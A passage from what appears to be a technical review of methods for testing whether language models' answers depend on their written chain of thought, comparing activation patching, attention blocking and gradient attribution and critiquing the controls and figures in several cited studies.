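| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 32 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 10, 12, 14–16, 21–31 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 28 | 0–8, 26, 27 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.0452 | 36 | 2–6, 8–14, 25–29, 33–35 |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.0137 | 36 | 0–2 |
| phi-2 | 0.0107 | 32 | 29–31 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0107 | 32 | 29–31 |
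| phi-1_5 | 0.0092 | 24 | 21, 22 |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 40 | 3–5, 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 36 | 33 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 36 | none |

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that models use reasoning text in narrow bands of layers and that size alone doesn't increase this use. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scores far higher than phi-4, which is nearly four times as large, and they suggest that training for reasoning explains the difference.

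The table's Qwen3-0.6B row is probably a mistaken copy of the phi-2 row. The two rows are identical in every column, and the Qwen3-0.6B row lists 32 layers, four more than the larger Qwen3-1.7B.

Six of the eleven rows also include the model's last layer, if layers are counted from zero. Patching activations at the reasoning's positions after the last layer should have no effect on the answer, so either the layer numbers are off by one or the program sometimes patched positions that produce the answer. The program could have done so because it uses the last few tokens of the prompt when it can't find the reasoning.

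Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a near-zero score doesn't prove the model ignored its reasoning. If the answer's position reads the reasoning in layer 5, patching the reasoning in layer 20 is too late to change the answer. A low score at layer 20 shows only that the model no longer depends on the reasoning's positions from that layer on. This explanation works less well for Qwen3-4B, which scores zero at every layer, including the lowest ones, where the answer's position has hardly read any of the reasoning yet.

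Mismatched positions could explain zeros even there. The program copies states between positions with the same number, but the prompt without reasoning is much shorter. Just after the question, it has "Final answer: Yes" where the longer prompt has a list of facts. The patch can therefore insert states that carry the answer, which may raise the answer's log-probability, and the index counts a rise as zero. At later positions, the shorter prompt has no tokens to copy from.

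The control has a related flaw. Both prompts begin with the same question, and a hidden state depends only on the text up to its position, so the states at the question's positions are the same in both runs. When the randomly chosen positions fall within the question, patching changes nothing, and the control drop is zero no matter how sensitive the model is to patching.

The prompts also limit what the results can show. On StrategyQA, the reasoning consists of facts and sub-questions supplied with the dataset, so the test doesn't involve text the model wrote itself. The TruthfulQA prompts contain no reasoning to bypass beyond the sentence "Let's think step by step". Of the 20 TruthfulQA scores, 17 were exactly zero and the highest was 0.009, which Sathyanarayanan and colleagues nonetheless call a near-total bypass of the reasoning. On 20 GSM8K problems with full written solutions, DialoGPT-large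 scored between 0 and 0.868, with an average of about 0.37, compared with 0.014 on StrategyQA. This difference is far larger than any between the models in the table.

### Moving hidden states into a direct answer

Mehrafarin and colleagues patched single hidden states from a reasoning run into a direct-answer run, then let the model continue writing. They avoided having to match positions between the two runs by always patching the last position of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer. With Qwen 2.5 7B, as with LLaMA 3.1 8B, at least one patch led to the right answer for nearly every problem (99.7% for Qwen, against 19.8% without patching).

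They also checked whether any disturbance would have the same effect. For 100 problems, they took about 65,000 transplants that had worked and replaced each transplanted state with a random vector of the same length. The answer was still right in 20.7% of cases. Vectors that pointed partly in the original direction produced the right answer more often, rising to 82.5% of cases at a cosine similarity of 0.75. So the content of the state matters, but about a fifth of the successes don't require it.

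It is less clear what that content is. Although the model is prompted to give only a number, it writes out a solution in many patched runs. Runs with full reasoning were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for runs with only a final answer. States from verbs worked 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for states from numbers that enter a calculation and 19.2% for states from its results. States from the first quarter of the trace worked 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for those from the last quarter.

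If the states held finished solutions, late tokens and results should work best. The opposite pattern suggests that many transplants override the instruction not to show steps, and the model then solves the problem again. In one example, the original trace didn't account for there being three cats to feed and gave the answer as 6 days. Transplanting a state from the word "need", near the start of that trace, led the model to write a new solution that included all three cats and reached the right answer, 2. The original trace may never have contained that solution in any form.

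Results from limiting the length of the reply support this reading. When the model could write at length, one well-chosen location in the first quarter of the trace recovered up to 80% of the problems, while the best location in any later quarter recovered at most 24%. When it could write fewer than 25 tokens, the last quarter did best, but only after a search through at least 50 locations. Late states apparently hold something close to an answer, but not at a consistent location.

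Mehrafarin and colleagues always used the same problem in both runs. Taking the state from reasoning about a different problem would help to show whether it contains a solution or only a tendency to reason step by step.

### Patching across the whole trace

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) included such a control in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 short arithmetic problems from the SVAMP dataset. One prompt contained an example with reasoning, and the model wrote its own reasoning for the new problem. The other contained an example with only an answer. Both led to the phrase "The answer is", so the patch could be applied at the same point in each.

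For each token of the reasoning, they copied one attention head's output into the run without reasoning, at the position just after that phrase. They repeated this for every head in every layer. They then compared the resulting next-token distribution with the one from the reasoning run, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to their midpoint, and it ranges from 0 to 0.693.

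No single head had a meaningful effect. Dura and colleagues then grouped the tokens by part of speech, selected the three most effective heads for each group, and patched all the selected heads together. This lowered the average divergence from 0.3865 to 0.2415, closing about 38% of the gap. They chose the heads for each problem by their effect on that same problem, which makes the improvement look larger than it would on new problems. Patching in random activations, with heads selected in a similar way, did not produce the same improvement.

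Activations from a different problem's reasoning also reduced the divergence, though by less. Part of the effect therefore doesn't come from intermediate results, and might come from something as general as the expected form of the answer. Divergence is also measured against the reasoning run's distribution, whether or not that run was right, and the model solved only 65.6% of the problems with reasoning.

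In a separate test, they set the outputs of the selected heads to zero. Accuracy with reasoning fell from 65.6% to zero, but only to 37.5% when they disabled randomly chosen heads instead. They disabled the heads while the model was writing its reasoning, so the result mostly shows that the model needs these heads to write. When the model answered bare sums such as "14 + 312 =" without reasoning, disabling the selected heads cut accuracy from 34.4% to 9.4%, while disabling random heads made no difference.

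The method is slow. Patching every head for a single token took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor, so a reasoning trace of 4,000 tokens would take around 33 hours, even with this very small model.

### Patching sparse features

A hidden state mixes many kinds of information, and an experimenter may want to move only some of it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as a topic or a type of word.

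In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein moved such features between two runs each of Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, open models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They used up to 1,000 pairs of prompts for GSM8K problems. One prompt in each pair contained only the problem, and the other also contained three worked solutions to other problems. They copied the features that differed most between the two runs into the run without examples, in layer 2 at the last token of the prompt, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

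In Pythia-2.8B, the patch raised the log-probability, in one setting by more than 3.2 with only two features. In Pythia-70M, the patch did not reliably help and often did harm. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting produces internal features that causally support the answer, but only in a large enough model.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether an answer depends on written reasoning, because the researchers recorded the models' states before the models had written any. The features carry the influence of three solved examples, which could be information about format or subject matter. In the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between the two kinds of prompt. Chen and colleagues infer that useful information is spread widely, but the result also makes it hard to tell what each feature did. They also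 trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, so the same entry may have different meanings in the two dictionaries.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, use reasoning that the model wrote itself and apply a single autoencoder to the runs with and without it. They find the features active at the answer's position in both runs, remove them from the run without reasoning, and measure how far the answer's probability falls. Across five models and four datasets, removing these shared features lowered the probability much more than removing the same number of other active features. In most of the models, the effect was strongest in the middle-to-late layers.

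They interpret a large fall as a sign of faithful reasoning, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on the chain. A model that ignored its chain completely would have much the same features in both runs, and removing them would damage its answer. They also test only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning, where it is least likely to need the chain.

### Blocking attention

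An experimenter can also leave the hidden states unchanged and stop other positions from attending to them. To do this, the experimenter sets the attention score for a blocked position to minus infinity before the head converts its scores into weights. The blocked position then gets a weight of zero, and the other weights grow so that they still sum to one. If a head gave weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three positions, blocking the first changes them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

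*Thought Anchors* stops all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head. For each later token, it takes the logarithm of the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block, then averages these values over each later sentence. This gives a score for every pair of sentences. The later words stay fixed, so the score leaves out any effect the sentence had by changing what the model wrote next.

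In this complete form, blocking a sentence is almost the same as deleting it, because no later token can get information from it. The only difference is that the text after it keeps its original position numbers. The method therefore has the same problems as deletion, and *Thought Anchors* has to assume that the block doesn't make the model behave unusually.

Blocking offers something new when it applies only to some of the later tokens. Jia and colleagues block only the answer's tokens. Preventing them from reading the question gives a distribution that they write as p(A | C), and preventing them from reading the chain gives p(A | P). They compare each with the ordinary distribution:

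KL-DE = KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

KL-Nec = KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) ).

KL-DE measures the direct effect of the question, and KL-Nec measures how necessary the chain is. In the earlier example, where losing access to the reasoning lowered an answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.5, KL-Nec is 0.37. If losing access to the question lowers it only to 0.8, KL-DE is about 0.04, so the answer depends much more on the chain. (KL-Nec turned out to be unreliable by itself when Jia and colleagues compared it with an outside measure of faithfulness.)

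The two blocks differ more than their formulas suggest. The question comes before the chain, so its hidden states contain nothing from the chain. Blocking the chain therefore removes it entirely, if the block also covers any words between the chain and the answer. In that case, KL-Nec is close to a graded version of comparing a full chain with an empty one.

Blocking the question closes its direct path to the answer but doesn't fully remove its influence, because the chain's hidden states were computed with the question in context. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues use the same block and deliberately keep those states. Their models were less accurate when the states were computed from the chain alone.

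As a result, p(A | C) does not measure which answer a reader could reach from the chain's text, and KL-DE can be close to zero even when the answer came from a hint the chain never mentions.

### Routes around the patch

An unchanged answer after a patch or a block may also mean that the same information reached the answer from somewhere else. Zhang and Nanda looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier work had identified three heads that copy the right name into the answer. When Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time and scored the effect by probability or logit difference, they found at most one of the three. Another difficulty, which Chen and colleagues mention, is that networks can contain backup circuits that compensate when another part fails.

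Patching many states at once, as Dura and colleagues did with attention heads, closes some of these routes, but a larger patch shows less about any particular part of the reasoning. If an experimenter replaces every hidden state, the patched run reproduces the run the states came from.

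## What do gradients show?

Editing, resampling and patching all need at least one new run of the model for each change tested. A gradient calculation scores every token at once, but it only shows the effect of very small changes.

### Three ways to score a token

Let F be the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of the answer, and let xₜ be the embedding of token t. The gradient ∂F/∂xₜ has one entry for each number in the embedding. Researchers reduce it to a single score in three main ways:

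- gradient norm: ‖∂F/∂xₜ‖
- gradient times input: xₜ · ∂F/∂xₜ
- integrated gradients: (xₜ − x′ₜ) · ∫ ∂F/∂xₜ dα, taken from α = 0 to α = 1, with the gradient computed at the input x′ + α(x − x′)

The norm is the length of the gradient. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, show that it gives the largest change in F per unit of distance that a tiny shift of the embedding could cause. The norm has no sign, so it can't show whether a token supports the answer or counts against it.

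Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the embedding by the matching entry of the gradient and adds the products. The result estimates how much F would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant.

Integrated gradients drop the assumption of a constant slope. The calculation starts from a baseline x′, an input meant to carry no information, moves all the embeddings in a straight line to their real values, and averages the gradient along the way. The scores then add up to exactly F(x) − F(x′). (Researchers call this property completeness, but it is unrelated to complete chains of thought.)

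### Saturation and the choice of baseline

In the invented example with a known mechanism, the answer has probability sigmoid(3p + 5c), and the evidence from the question (p) and from the chain (c) are both 1. The log-probability rises by 0.693 between no evidence at all and the full input. The methods divide this rise very differently:

| Score | Chain | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the full input | 0.0017 | 0.0010 |
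| Gradient times input | 0.0017 | 0.0010 |
| Integrated gradients from p = 0, c = 0 | 0.433 | 0.260 |
| Integrated gradients from p = 1, c = 0 | 0.048 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from p = 1, c = −1 | 2.13 | 0 |

The first two rows are almost zero because of saturation, meaning the answer is already so probable that slightly more or less evidence hardly matters. On the straight line from zero to the full input, the slope in c is 2.5 at the start, 0.09 halfway and 0.0017 at the end, and 97% of the rise happens in the first half. Integrated gradients include that steep first half, which a gradient at the full input misses.

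Scoring the logit instead of the log-probability would help here, because 3p + 5c has the same slopes everywhere. But operations inside a network can also flatten its response. If the network takes the larger of two signals, for example, the slope for the smaller one is zero.

The last three rows use the same model and input and differ only in the baseline. A neutral question and chain as the baseline divides the credit 5 to 3. The chain gets little credit when the baseline is the real question with an empty chain, and a great deal when the baseline chain argues for the opposite answer. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that a score has meaning only relative to choices like these, which they want researchers to report. The path from the baseline to the real input also affects the scores. If the question's evidence is added first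 and the chain's second, the question gets 0.645 of the rise and the chain 0.048.

Programs approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at a limited number of points. In the example, 50 evenly spaced points ending at the full input give the chain 0.408 instead of 0.433, and five points give it only 0.217. The ratio stays 5 to 3 here, but it might change in a real network, where different tokens can saturate at different places.

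Integrated gradients has a further problem in real networks, because the points between the baseline and the input are blends of embeddings that match no actual words. Liu and colleagues tested the methods on six models and two tasks, predicting the last word of a story passage and of a translation. They set the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and measured how far the correct word's log-probability fell. Gradient times input did better than integrated gradients in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in one, and the two differed by 0.01 or less in the other five. Liu and colleagues suspect that near the zero baseline, a few early tokens receive attention regardless of their content, which distorts the average.

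This result depends partly on what replaces the chosen tokens. Liu and colleagues found the largest gap for Gemma-3 1B on the story passages, where replacing the tokens with zeros produced falls of 1.56 and 0.69. When they used padding tokens instead, the falls were 0.80 and 0.81.

### Comparing the question with the chain

In an early study, *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) used gradients to test whether a chain of thought makes a model rely more on the important words of a question. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, 50 questions from each of four datasets. They marked the relevant words by hand and scored them by gradient norm and by gradient times input. The scores were lower with a chain of thought than without one on every dataset. The scores with a chain of thought also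 changed less when Wu and colleagues reworded the questions or sampled new outputs, except for the smaller GPT-Neo on reworded questions about coin flips.

The lower scores may have little to do with reasoning. Wu and colleagues suggest that the scores fall because a longer text spreads the gradient over more tokens. GPT-J solved only two of the 50 arithmetic problems with a chain of thought and one without, so the arithmetic results mostly describe chains that led to wrong answers.

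Dividing by the total gradient makes texts easier to compare. Jia and colleagues take gₜ, the norm of the gradient of the answer's loss (its negative log-probability) at token t, and compute two shares:

Grad-DE = Σ gₜ over the question / Σ gₜ over the question, chain and answer

Grad-Nec = Σ gₜ over the chain / Σ gₜ over the question, chain and answer

If the norms add up to 2 over the question, 7 over the chain and 1 over the answer's own earlier tokens, Grad-DE is 0.2 and Grad-Nec is 0.7. Jia and colleagues read a high Grad-DE as reliance on the direct path and a high Grad-Nec as dependence on the chain.

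The division cancels any flatness shared by all the gradients, as it did in the sigmoid example. Jia and colleagues saw a similar benefit in a model trained to repair code. KL-DE, which is measured by blocking attention to the question, rose and fell with how certain the answer was, while Grad-DE changed much more smoothly.

The "DE" in Grad-DE stands for direct effect, but the measure also includes some of the question's influence that passes through the chain. The question's embeddings affect the chain's hidden states, which the answer depends on, and the gradient includes this path.

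The shares also depend on how long the question and the chain are. If every token has the same gradient norm, a question of 100 tokens and a chain of 1,900 give a Grad-Nec of 0.95, ignoring the answer's own tokens, although no token in the chain matters more than any in the question. A model could therefore raise its Grad-Nec just by writing more. Answers with several tokens also distort the shares, because the gradient of a token's log-probability shrinks as the model becomes more certain of that token. If a model is sure of "120" but unsure whether a period or a line break comes next, the shares may mostly reflect that second choice. Jia and colleagues call these measures diagnostics rather than definitive causal tests, which leaves open whether the shares rank models correctly.

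### Influence through the choice of words

Gradients are computed with the trace held fixed. A tiny change in the hidden states used to choose a token usually leaves the token unchanged, and a larger change may switch it to a different one. Because this switch is abrupt, the backward calculation stops at the token's embedding and doesn't reach the computation that chose the token.

Suppose the chain for 5! first expands the factorial and then states the product, 120. Nearly all of the final answer's gradient may fall on "120", even if the model would have written a different product without the expansion. The gradient includes the expansion's effect on the answer through attention to its hidden states, either directly or through later positions, but not its effect on which product the model wrote. Gradients are especially likely to understate the importance of plans for this reason. In *Thought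 Anchors*, the proposal to convert a number to decimal mattered because of the calculation it led the model to write.

One remedy is to score how much each piece of text depends on the pieces before it, then follow the links. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, build a graph of such scores in which the weights leading into each piece add up to one. Suppose 0.9 of the answer's weight comes from the last line of the chain and 0.1 from the question, while 0.7 of that line's weight comes from a hint in the prompt and 0.3 from the question. The hint's weight in the answer is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, all of it indirect. They report that following the links made attributions to the prompt more accurate, with average gains of up to 40%. The graph still describes a single text, so it can't show what the model would have written instead.

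Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, bring in other possible texts by borrowing the policy gradient from reinforcement learning. For an outcome J, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and an internal quantity h, they compute

The gradient is ∂J/∂h = Σ A(sₜ, aₜ) × ∂ log p(aₜ | sₜ) / ∂h, summed over the tokens aₜ of a trace and averaged over sampled traces.

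Here A is the advantage of writing token aₜ after the text sₜ. When a token makes success more likely, whatever made that token likely gets credit, so the calculation doesn't have to differentiate through the choice of token. Li and colleagues combine this with integrated gradients to find neurons and sparse features that matter for reasoning across many problems. They don't use it to score the sentences of one trace, and estimating the advantages loses some of the speed that makes gradients attractive.

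*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that noise can accumulate from one generation step to the next when scores are added up over a long output.

### Removing the steps with the smallest gradients

If gradients identify the steps an answer needs, deleting the low-scoring steps should not change the answer. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, using five reasoning models and two sets of competition mathematics problems, HARP and MATH-500.

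They kept only problems that a model solved with its chain and failed without it in at least four of five attempts. From each chain they removed every step that stated the answer or was enough on its own to produce it. They then cut the chain at the earliest point where the model could answer correctly. These filters left between 114 and 235 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, depending on the model.

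For every pair of steps, they measured the influence of the earlier step i on the later step j:

I(i, j) = ‖ ∂ (sum of the probabilities of the tokens in step j) / ∂ (embeddings of step i) ‖

The norm covers all the embeddings in step i together. One backward pass for each step j fills in its influence scores for all earlier steps. The search for a small core of steps then has two stages:

1. Start from the last step and add the earlier steps that account for a chosen fraction of the influence on it. Do the same for each added step, working backward. Use the smallest fraction, from 10% to 100%, that leaves an acceptable chain.
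2. Rank the remaining steps by their average influence on later steps. Try to delete them one at a time, lowest first, and keep a deletion only if the chain is still acceptable. Stop when no single deletion is.

A chain is acceptable if at least four of five forced answers after it are correct and the chain itself isn't too improbable under the model. The second condition rules out chains that are nearly as improbable as the bare answer.

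For comparison, Nikankin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro read the steps, choose the relevant ones and rank them. They also tried deleting steps in random order, without the first stage. The table gives the average size of the core as a percentage of the steps in the shortened chain, so lower is better:

| Problems and ranking | GPT-OSS 20B | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | OLMo-3 7B |
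|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, gradient | 23.0 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| HARP, random | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 24.1 |
| HARP, language model | 31.7 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 35.3 |
| MATH-500, gradient | 30.8 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 18.0 |
| MATH-500, random | 33.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
| MATH-500, language model | 42.5 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 34.1 |

Nikankin and colleagues write that the gradient ranking consistently finds the smallest core. It does so in nine of the ten cases, but its core is only 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points smaller than the one found with random order. In the tenth case, OLMo-3 on HARP, random order finds a core that is 2.2 points smaller.

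Random order does so well because the ranking only sets the order in which deletions are tried, and whether each deletion is kept depends on the model's answer. Different orders can still produce different cores, since deleting one of two interchangeable steps makes the other indispensable. The main practical benefit of the gradients may be speed, because random order has to try every step and takes much longer. The small size of the cores, at most 31% of the steps with the gradient ranking, is mostly evidence about deletion rather than about the gradients.

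The language model's ranking was worse than random order in all ten cases. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that hidden states contain information about a step's importance that the text lacks. They trained a probe to predict from a step's hidden states whether the step was discarded in the first stage or remained in the core. The probe was right 80–84% of the time, compared with at most about 60% for Gemini. Probes trained on labels from the random deletions did nearly as well, at 75–83%. The probe therefore seems to detect whether a step can be removed, and doesn't depend on the gradient ranking.

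Changing the type of gradient made little difference on MATH-500. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the core was 27.8% of the steps with the plain gradient, 29.2% with gradient times input, and 26.1% with integrated gradients, compared with 30.0% for random order. Integrated gradients used only five points, with the average token of the chain as the baseline. Nikankin and colleagues judged its small advantage not worth the extra computation and kept the plain gradient.

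### Training on the segments with the largest gradients

Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, used integrated gradients to decide which parts of a trace a model should learn from. They split traces at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and scored each token by its effect on the correct answer, with a padding token as the baseline and 50 points. For a segment of N tokens they computed

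strength = Σ |IG| / √N

consistency = |Σ IG| / Σ |IG|

where IG is a token's signed score. Four tokens with scores of 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2 have a strength of 0.4 and a consistency of 0.25. Wang and colleagues interpret very high consistency as a sign of shallow text, such as an explanation added after the answer, and moderate consistency as a sign that the model is weighing possibilities.

In traces that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote itself, 30–40% of the segments accounted for 80% of the total strength. Wang and colleagues selected the strongest segments, up to 70% of the total strength, and dropped those with a consistency above 0.8. About 40% of the important segments came after the first segment to reach the correct answer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to useful checking, but these later segments would also have high strength if the model copied its answer from a late restatement.

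They then trained models on traces for 817 mathematics problems. The models saw each trace in full, but only the selected segments counted toward the training loss. These are the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, averaged over six benchmarks. Accuracy appears twice, once for answers built from the most probable token at each step and once for randomly sampled answers:

| Text that counts in training | Accuracy, most probable tokens | Accuracy, sampled | Average length in tokens (most probable) |
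|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 44.8% | 50.9% | 16,520 |
| Random third of the segments | 45.1% | 50.8% | 15,138 |
| High-strength segments | 46.9% | 51.4% | 14,715 |
| High strength, consistency up to 0.8 | 46.9% | 51.7% | 13,506 |

Unlike in the deletion study, random selection brought almost no benefit. But the gain of 2.1 points in the first column is fragile. On the AIME 2024 benchmark, the model solved four more of the 30 problems, which alone adds 2.2 points to the average. When Wang and colleagues changed the list of phrases that mark the segments, this accuracy rose by another 4.6 points, while accuracy with sampling fell slightly. The sampled results are more reliable because they use at least six answers per problem. They show gains of 0.8, 0.3 and 1.6 points over whole-trace training for the three main models.

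Better training results are also weak evidence of whether the original answers depended on the selected segments. Wang and colleagues argue that integrated gradients capture indirect as well as direct influence, but on a finished trace they capture only influence through hidden states. For two of the three models, stronger models wrote the traces and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B supplied the gradients, so those scores describe how one model responds to another model's reasoning.

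### The cost of a gradient

For one example in Liu and colleagues' tests, the forward run took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027. The backward pass was short because it computed gradients only for the embeddings, not the network's parameters. At that rate, scoring every token against one answer takes about as long as 1.4 forward runs, and integrated gradients with 50 points takes about as long as 70. For a trace of 144 sentences, deleting each sentence once takes 144 forward runs, and the resampling in *Thought Anchors* takes 14,400 rollouts. Wang and colleagues needed about 7 GPU-hours to score a set of traces, almost as much as the 8 hours for a full training run of the 7-billion-parameter model.

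Gradients lose most of their advantage over deletion when an experimenter wants the influence of every step on every later step. They then need one backward pass for each later step, while deletion, as in AttriCoT, needs one forward run for each earlier step. Deletion also measures the effect of removing a step, which a gradient can only estimate. Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers can't do it for models that companies offer only as a service.

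## How well do the methods agree with one another?

Most studies so far use one method, and the models and problems vary from study to study, so when two studies disagree, the difference may come from the method, the models or the problems. A few researchers have run two methods on the same traces. The closest such comparison is between editing the text of a step and patching the hidden states behind it.

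### Editing a step and patching the same step

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B lists of facts about made-up words, which the models couldn't have learned in training. Each question named a starting word and two to six relations to follow from it. A miniature list might say that the friend of Dax is Wug, the boss of Wug is Fep and the boss of Blick is Zorp. A model asked for the boss of Dax's friend writes "Wug" as a step and then answers "Fep".

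For each step, they also made a version of the prompt with one fact changed. If Dax's friend is Blick, the answer becomes Zorp. The original list also leads from Blick to Zorp, so a model that somehow has Blick in place of Wug can reach Zorp from there. They brought this about in two ways:

- Text edit: change "Wug" to "Blick" in the original trace, cut everything after it and let the model continue.
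- Patch: keep the word "Wug", but replace the hidden states at its tokens after one layer with those recorded at "Blick" in the other run. Then let the model continue.

Either test succeeded only if the model answered "Zorp". They used only problems that the model had solved in the required format, which were 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B and 120 of 250 for Qwen3-1.7B. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, mostly with patches after layer 8:

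| Test | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Text edit | 88.2% |
| Patch at the step | 76.9% |
| Same hidden states patched at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch at the fact in the prompt, before the model writes its steps | 83% |
| Patch after the model has given its answer | 0% |

Another control was to patch in the states for a word from a different problem. The model gave that word as its answer in only 1–15% of cases, so patching a word in doesn't simply make the model repeat it.

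In a case-by-case comparison of the two tests, 111 answers changed only under the edit and 14 only under the patch. The percentages imply that about 640 changed under both and about 86 under neither. The tests therefore agreed in about 85% of cases, while two unrelated tests that changed answers at the same rates would agree in about 71%.

Edits succeeded more often than the patch, by 20.2 percentage points on problems with two lookups and 6.6 points on problems with six. The patch's success rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every length, so the edits' success rate must have fallen from at least 95% on the shortest problems to somewhere around 84% on the longest.

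### Do edits overstate dependence, or do patches miss some of it?

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the steps, and advise treating estimates from edits as an upper bound. The model may follow an edited word even if it would not have relied on the original one. On a problem that requires two lookups, for example, it might have worked out the answer from the question before writing anything.

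But the paper's own control suggests that patching misses some real dependence. Because the words are made up, the answer has to come from the facts in the prompt, yet patching the relevant fact changed the answer in only 83% of cases. Patching probably misses some cases at the written step too. To correct for this, we can divide 76.9% by 83%, which gives 93%, slightly above the rate for edits. (The paper puts this ratio at 96%.) The correction is rough, since patching may not fail equally often in both places, but it is large enough to remove the gap between patches and edits.

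A patch can also miss some of the original word's influence. The word "Wug" is still in the text, and its hidden states up to layer 8 are unchanged, so information about it can still reach later positions through the lowest layers. If the two words have different numbers of tokens, the patch covers only part of one of them. Replacing the embeddings and the states in every layer would be almost the same as editing the text. Because the edit replaces more than the patch, some difference between the tests is expected even if neither is wrong.

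The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its answer as predicted in 54.8% of patches and 67.6% of edits. (The paper gives the gap as 9.9 points, perhaps for matched cases.) For patches, the rate fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six, which Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take to mean that the weaker model's steps become decorative as problems get harder. But edits succeeded only 9 to 19 points more often at each length, so their rate must have fallen steeply too. If the model starts from the changed value and then gets a later lookup wrong, it has used the changed step, but the strict criterion counts this as a failure. The model probably makes many such mistakes, since it solves fewer than half of the problems.

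### Edits that the model notices

In another comparison, editing the text had much less effect than patching. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers, using 256 traces with a fixed wording. For 111 + 435, the trace begins 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541. They changed the second "511" to "611" and checked whether the model wrote 641 as the next sum. The model followed this kind of edit in 21.1% of cases. When they instead patched the hidden states at the same position in a middle layer, the model usually gave the altered sum.

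Kang and colleagues suspected that the model detects the inconsistency in its early layers and then stops attending to the edited number. To test this, they kept the edit but forced the model to use attention weights recorded on other, unedited problems. The altered sum then appeared in 73.3% of cases. With weights recorded on edited problems, it appeared in 14.7%, so forcing the weights doesn't by itself produce the effect. They also raised the rate to 56.6% by subtracting a direction in activation space associated with retracting earlier steps.

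Kang and colleagues suspect that the forced weights damage the computation, because at another step, where the model only has to copy the final sum, the weights made the altered number less common. The evidence that the model detects edits is therefore strongest for the step they studied most closely.

Repetition in the trace explains much of the low rate. Changing only the first "511" altered the next sum in 9.4% of cases, while changing both copies altered it in every case. The trace also states the sum twice at the end. Changing only the last statement never affected the final answer, while changing both affected it in 99.2% of cases. In the lookup task, an edited step has no second copy beside it, so only the fact list contradicts it. Whether the effects of edits appear stronger or weaker than those of patches may depend on how easily the model can detect a contradiction.

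The result also depends on whether the experimenter measures an edit's effect on the next step or on the final answer. Across five steps of the addition traces, an edit changed the number immediately after it in 39.3% of cases on average. Kang and colleagues then let the model write the rest of the trace and labeled 60 continuations by hand. Only 3.3% carried the error through to a wrong final answer, and in 73.3% the model openly corrected it.

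### A mediation index of zero

The CoT Mediation Index, which compares patching the reasoning with patching random positions, gives Qwen3-4B a score of 0.0000 on StrategyQA. This seems to conflict with the 76.9% for the same model on the lookup task. But the two experiments have little in common beyond the model and the use of patching:

| | Lookup task | CoT Mediation Index |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Lookups among made-up words | Yes-or-no questions about the real world |
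| Reasoning | Written by the model | Supplied with the dataset |
| Source of the patched states | A run in which the step names a different word | A prompt without reasoning |
| Positions patched | One step | All of the reasoning |
| Score | Share of answers that change to a predicted word | Fall in a reference answer's log-probability compared with a control, with any rise counted as zero |
| Floor | None | Very small effects count as zero |
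| Layers | One | Average over all 36 |

The choice of source run may matter most. Patching in states from a prompt without reasoning removes the evidence for an answer, while patching in states from the altered lookup problem supplies evidence for a different one. In the invented example with a known mechanism, deleting the chain did not change the answer, but reversing the chain flipped it. A model that already knows the answer to a StrategyQA question could keep it after losing the reasoning, yet still give the wrong word when a step is patched.

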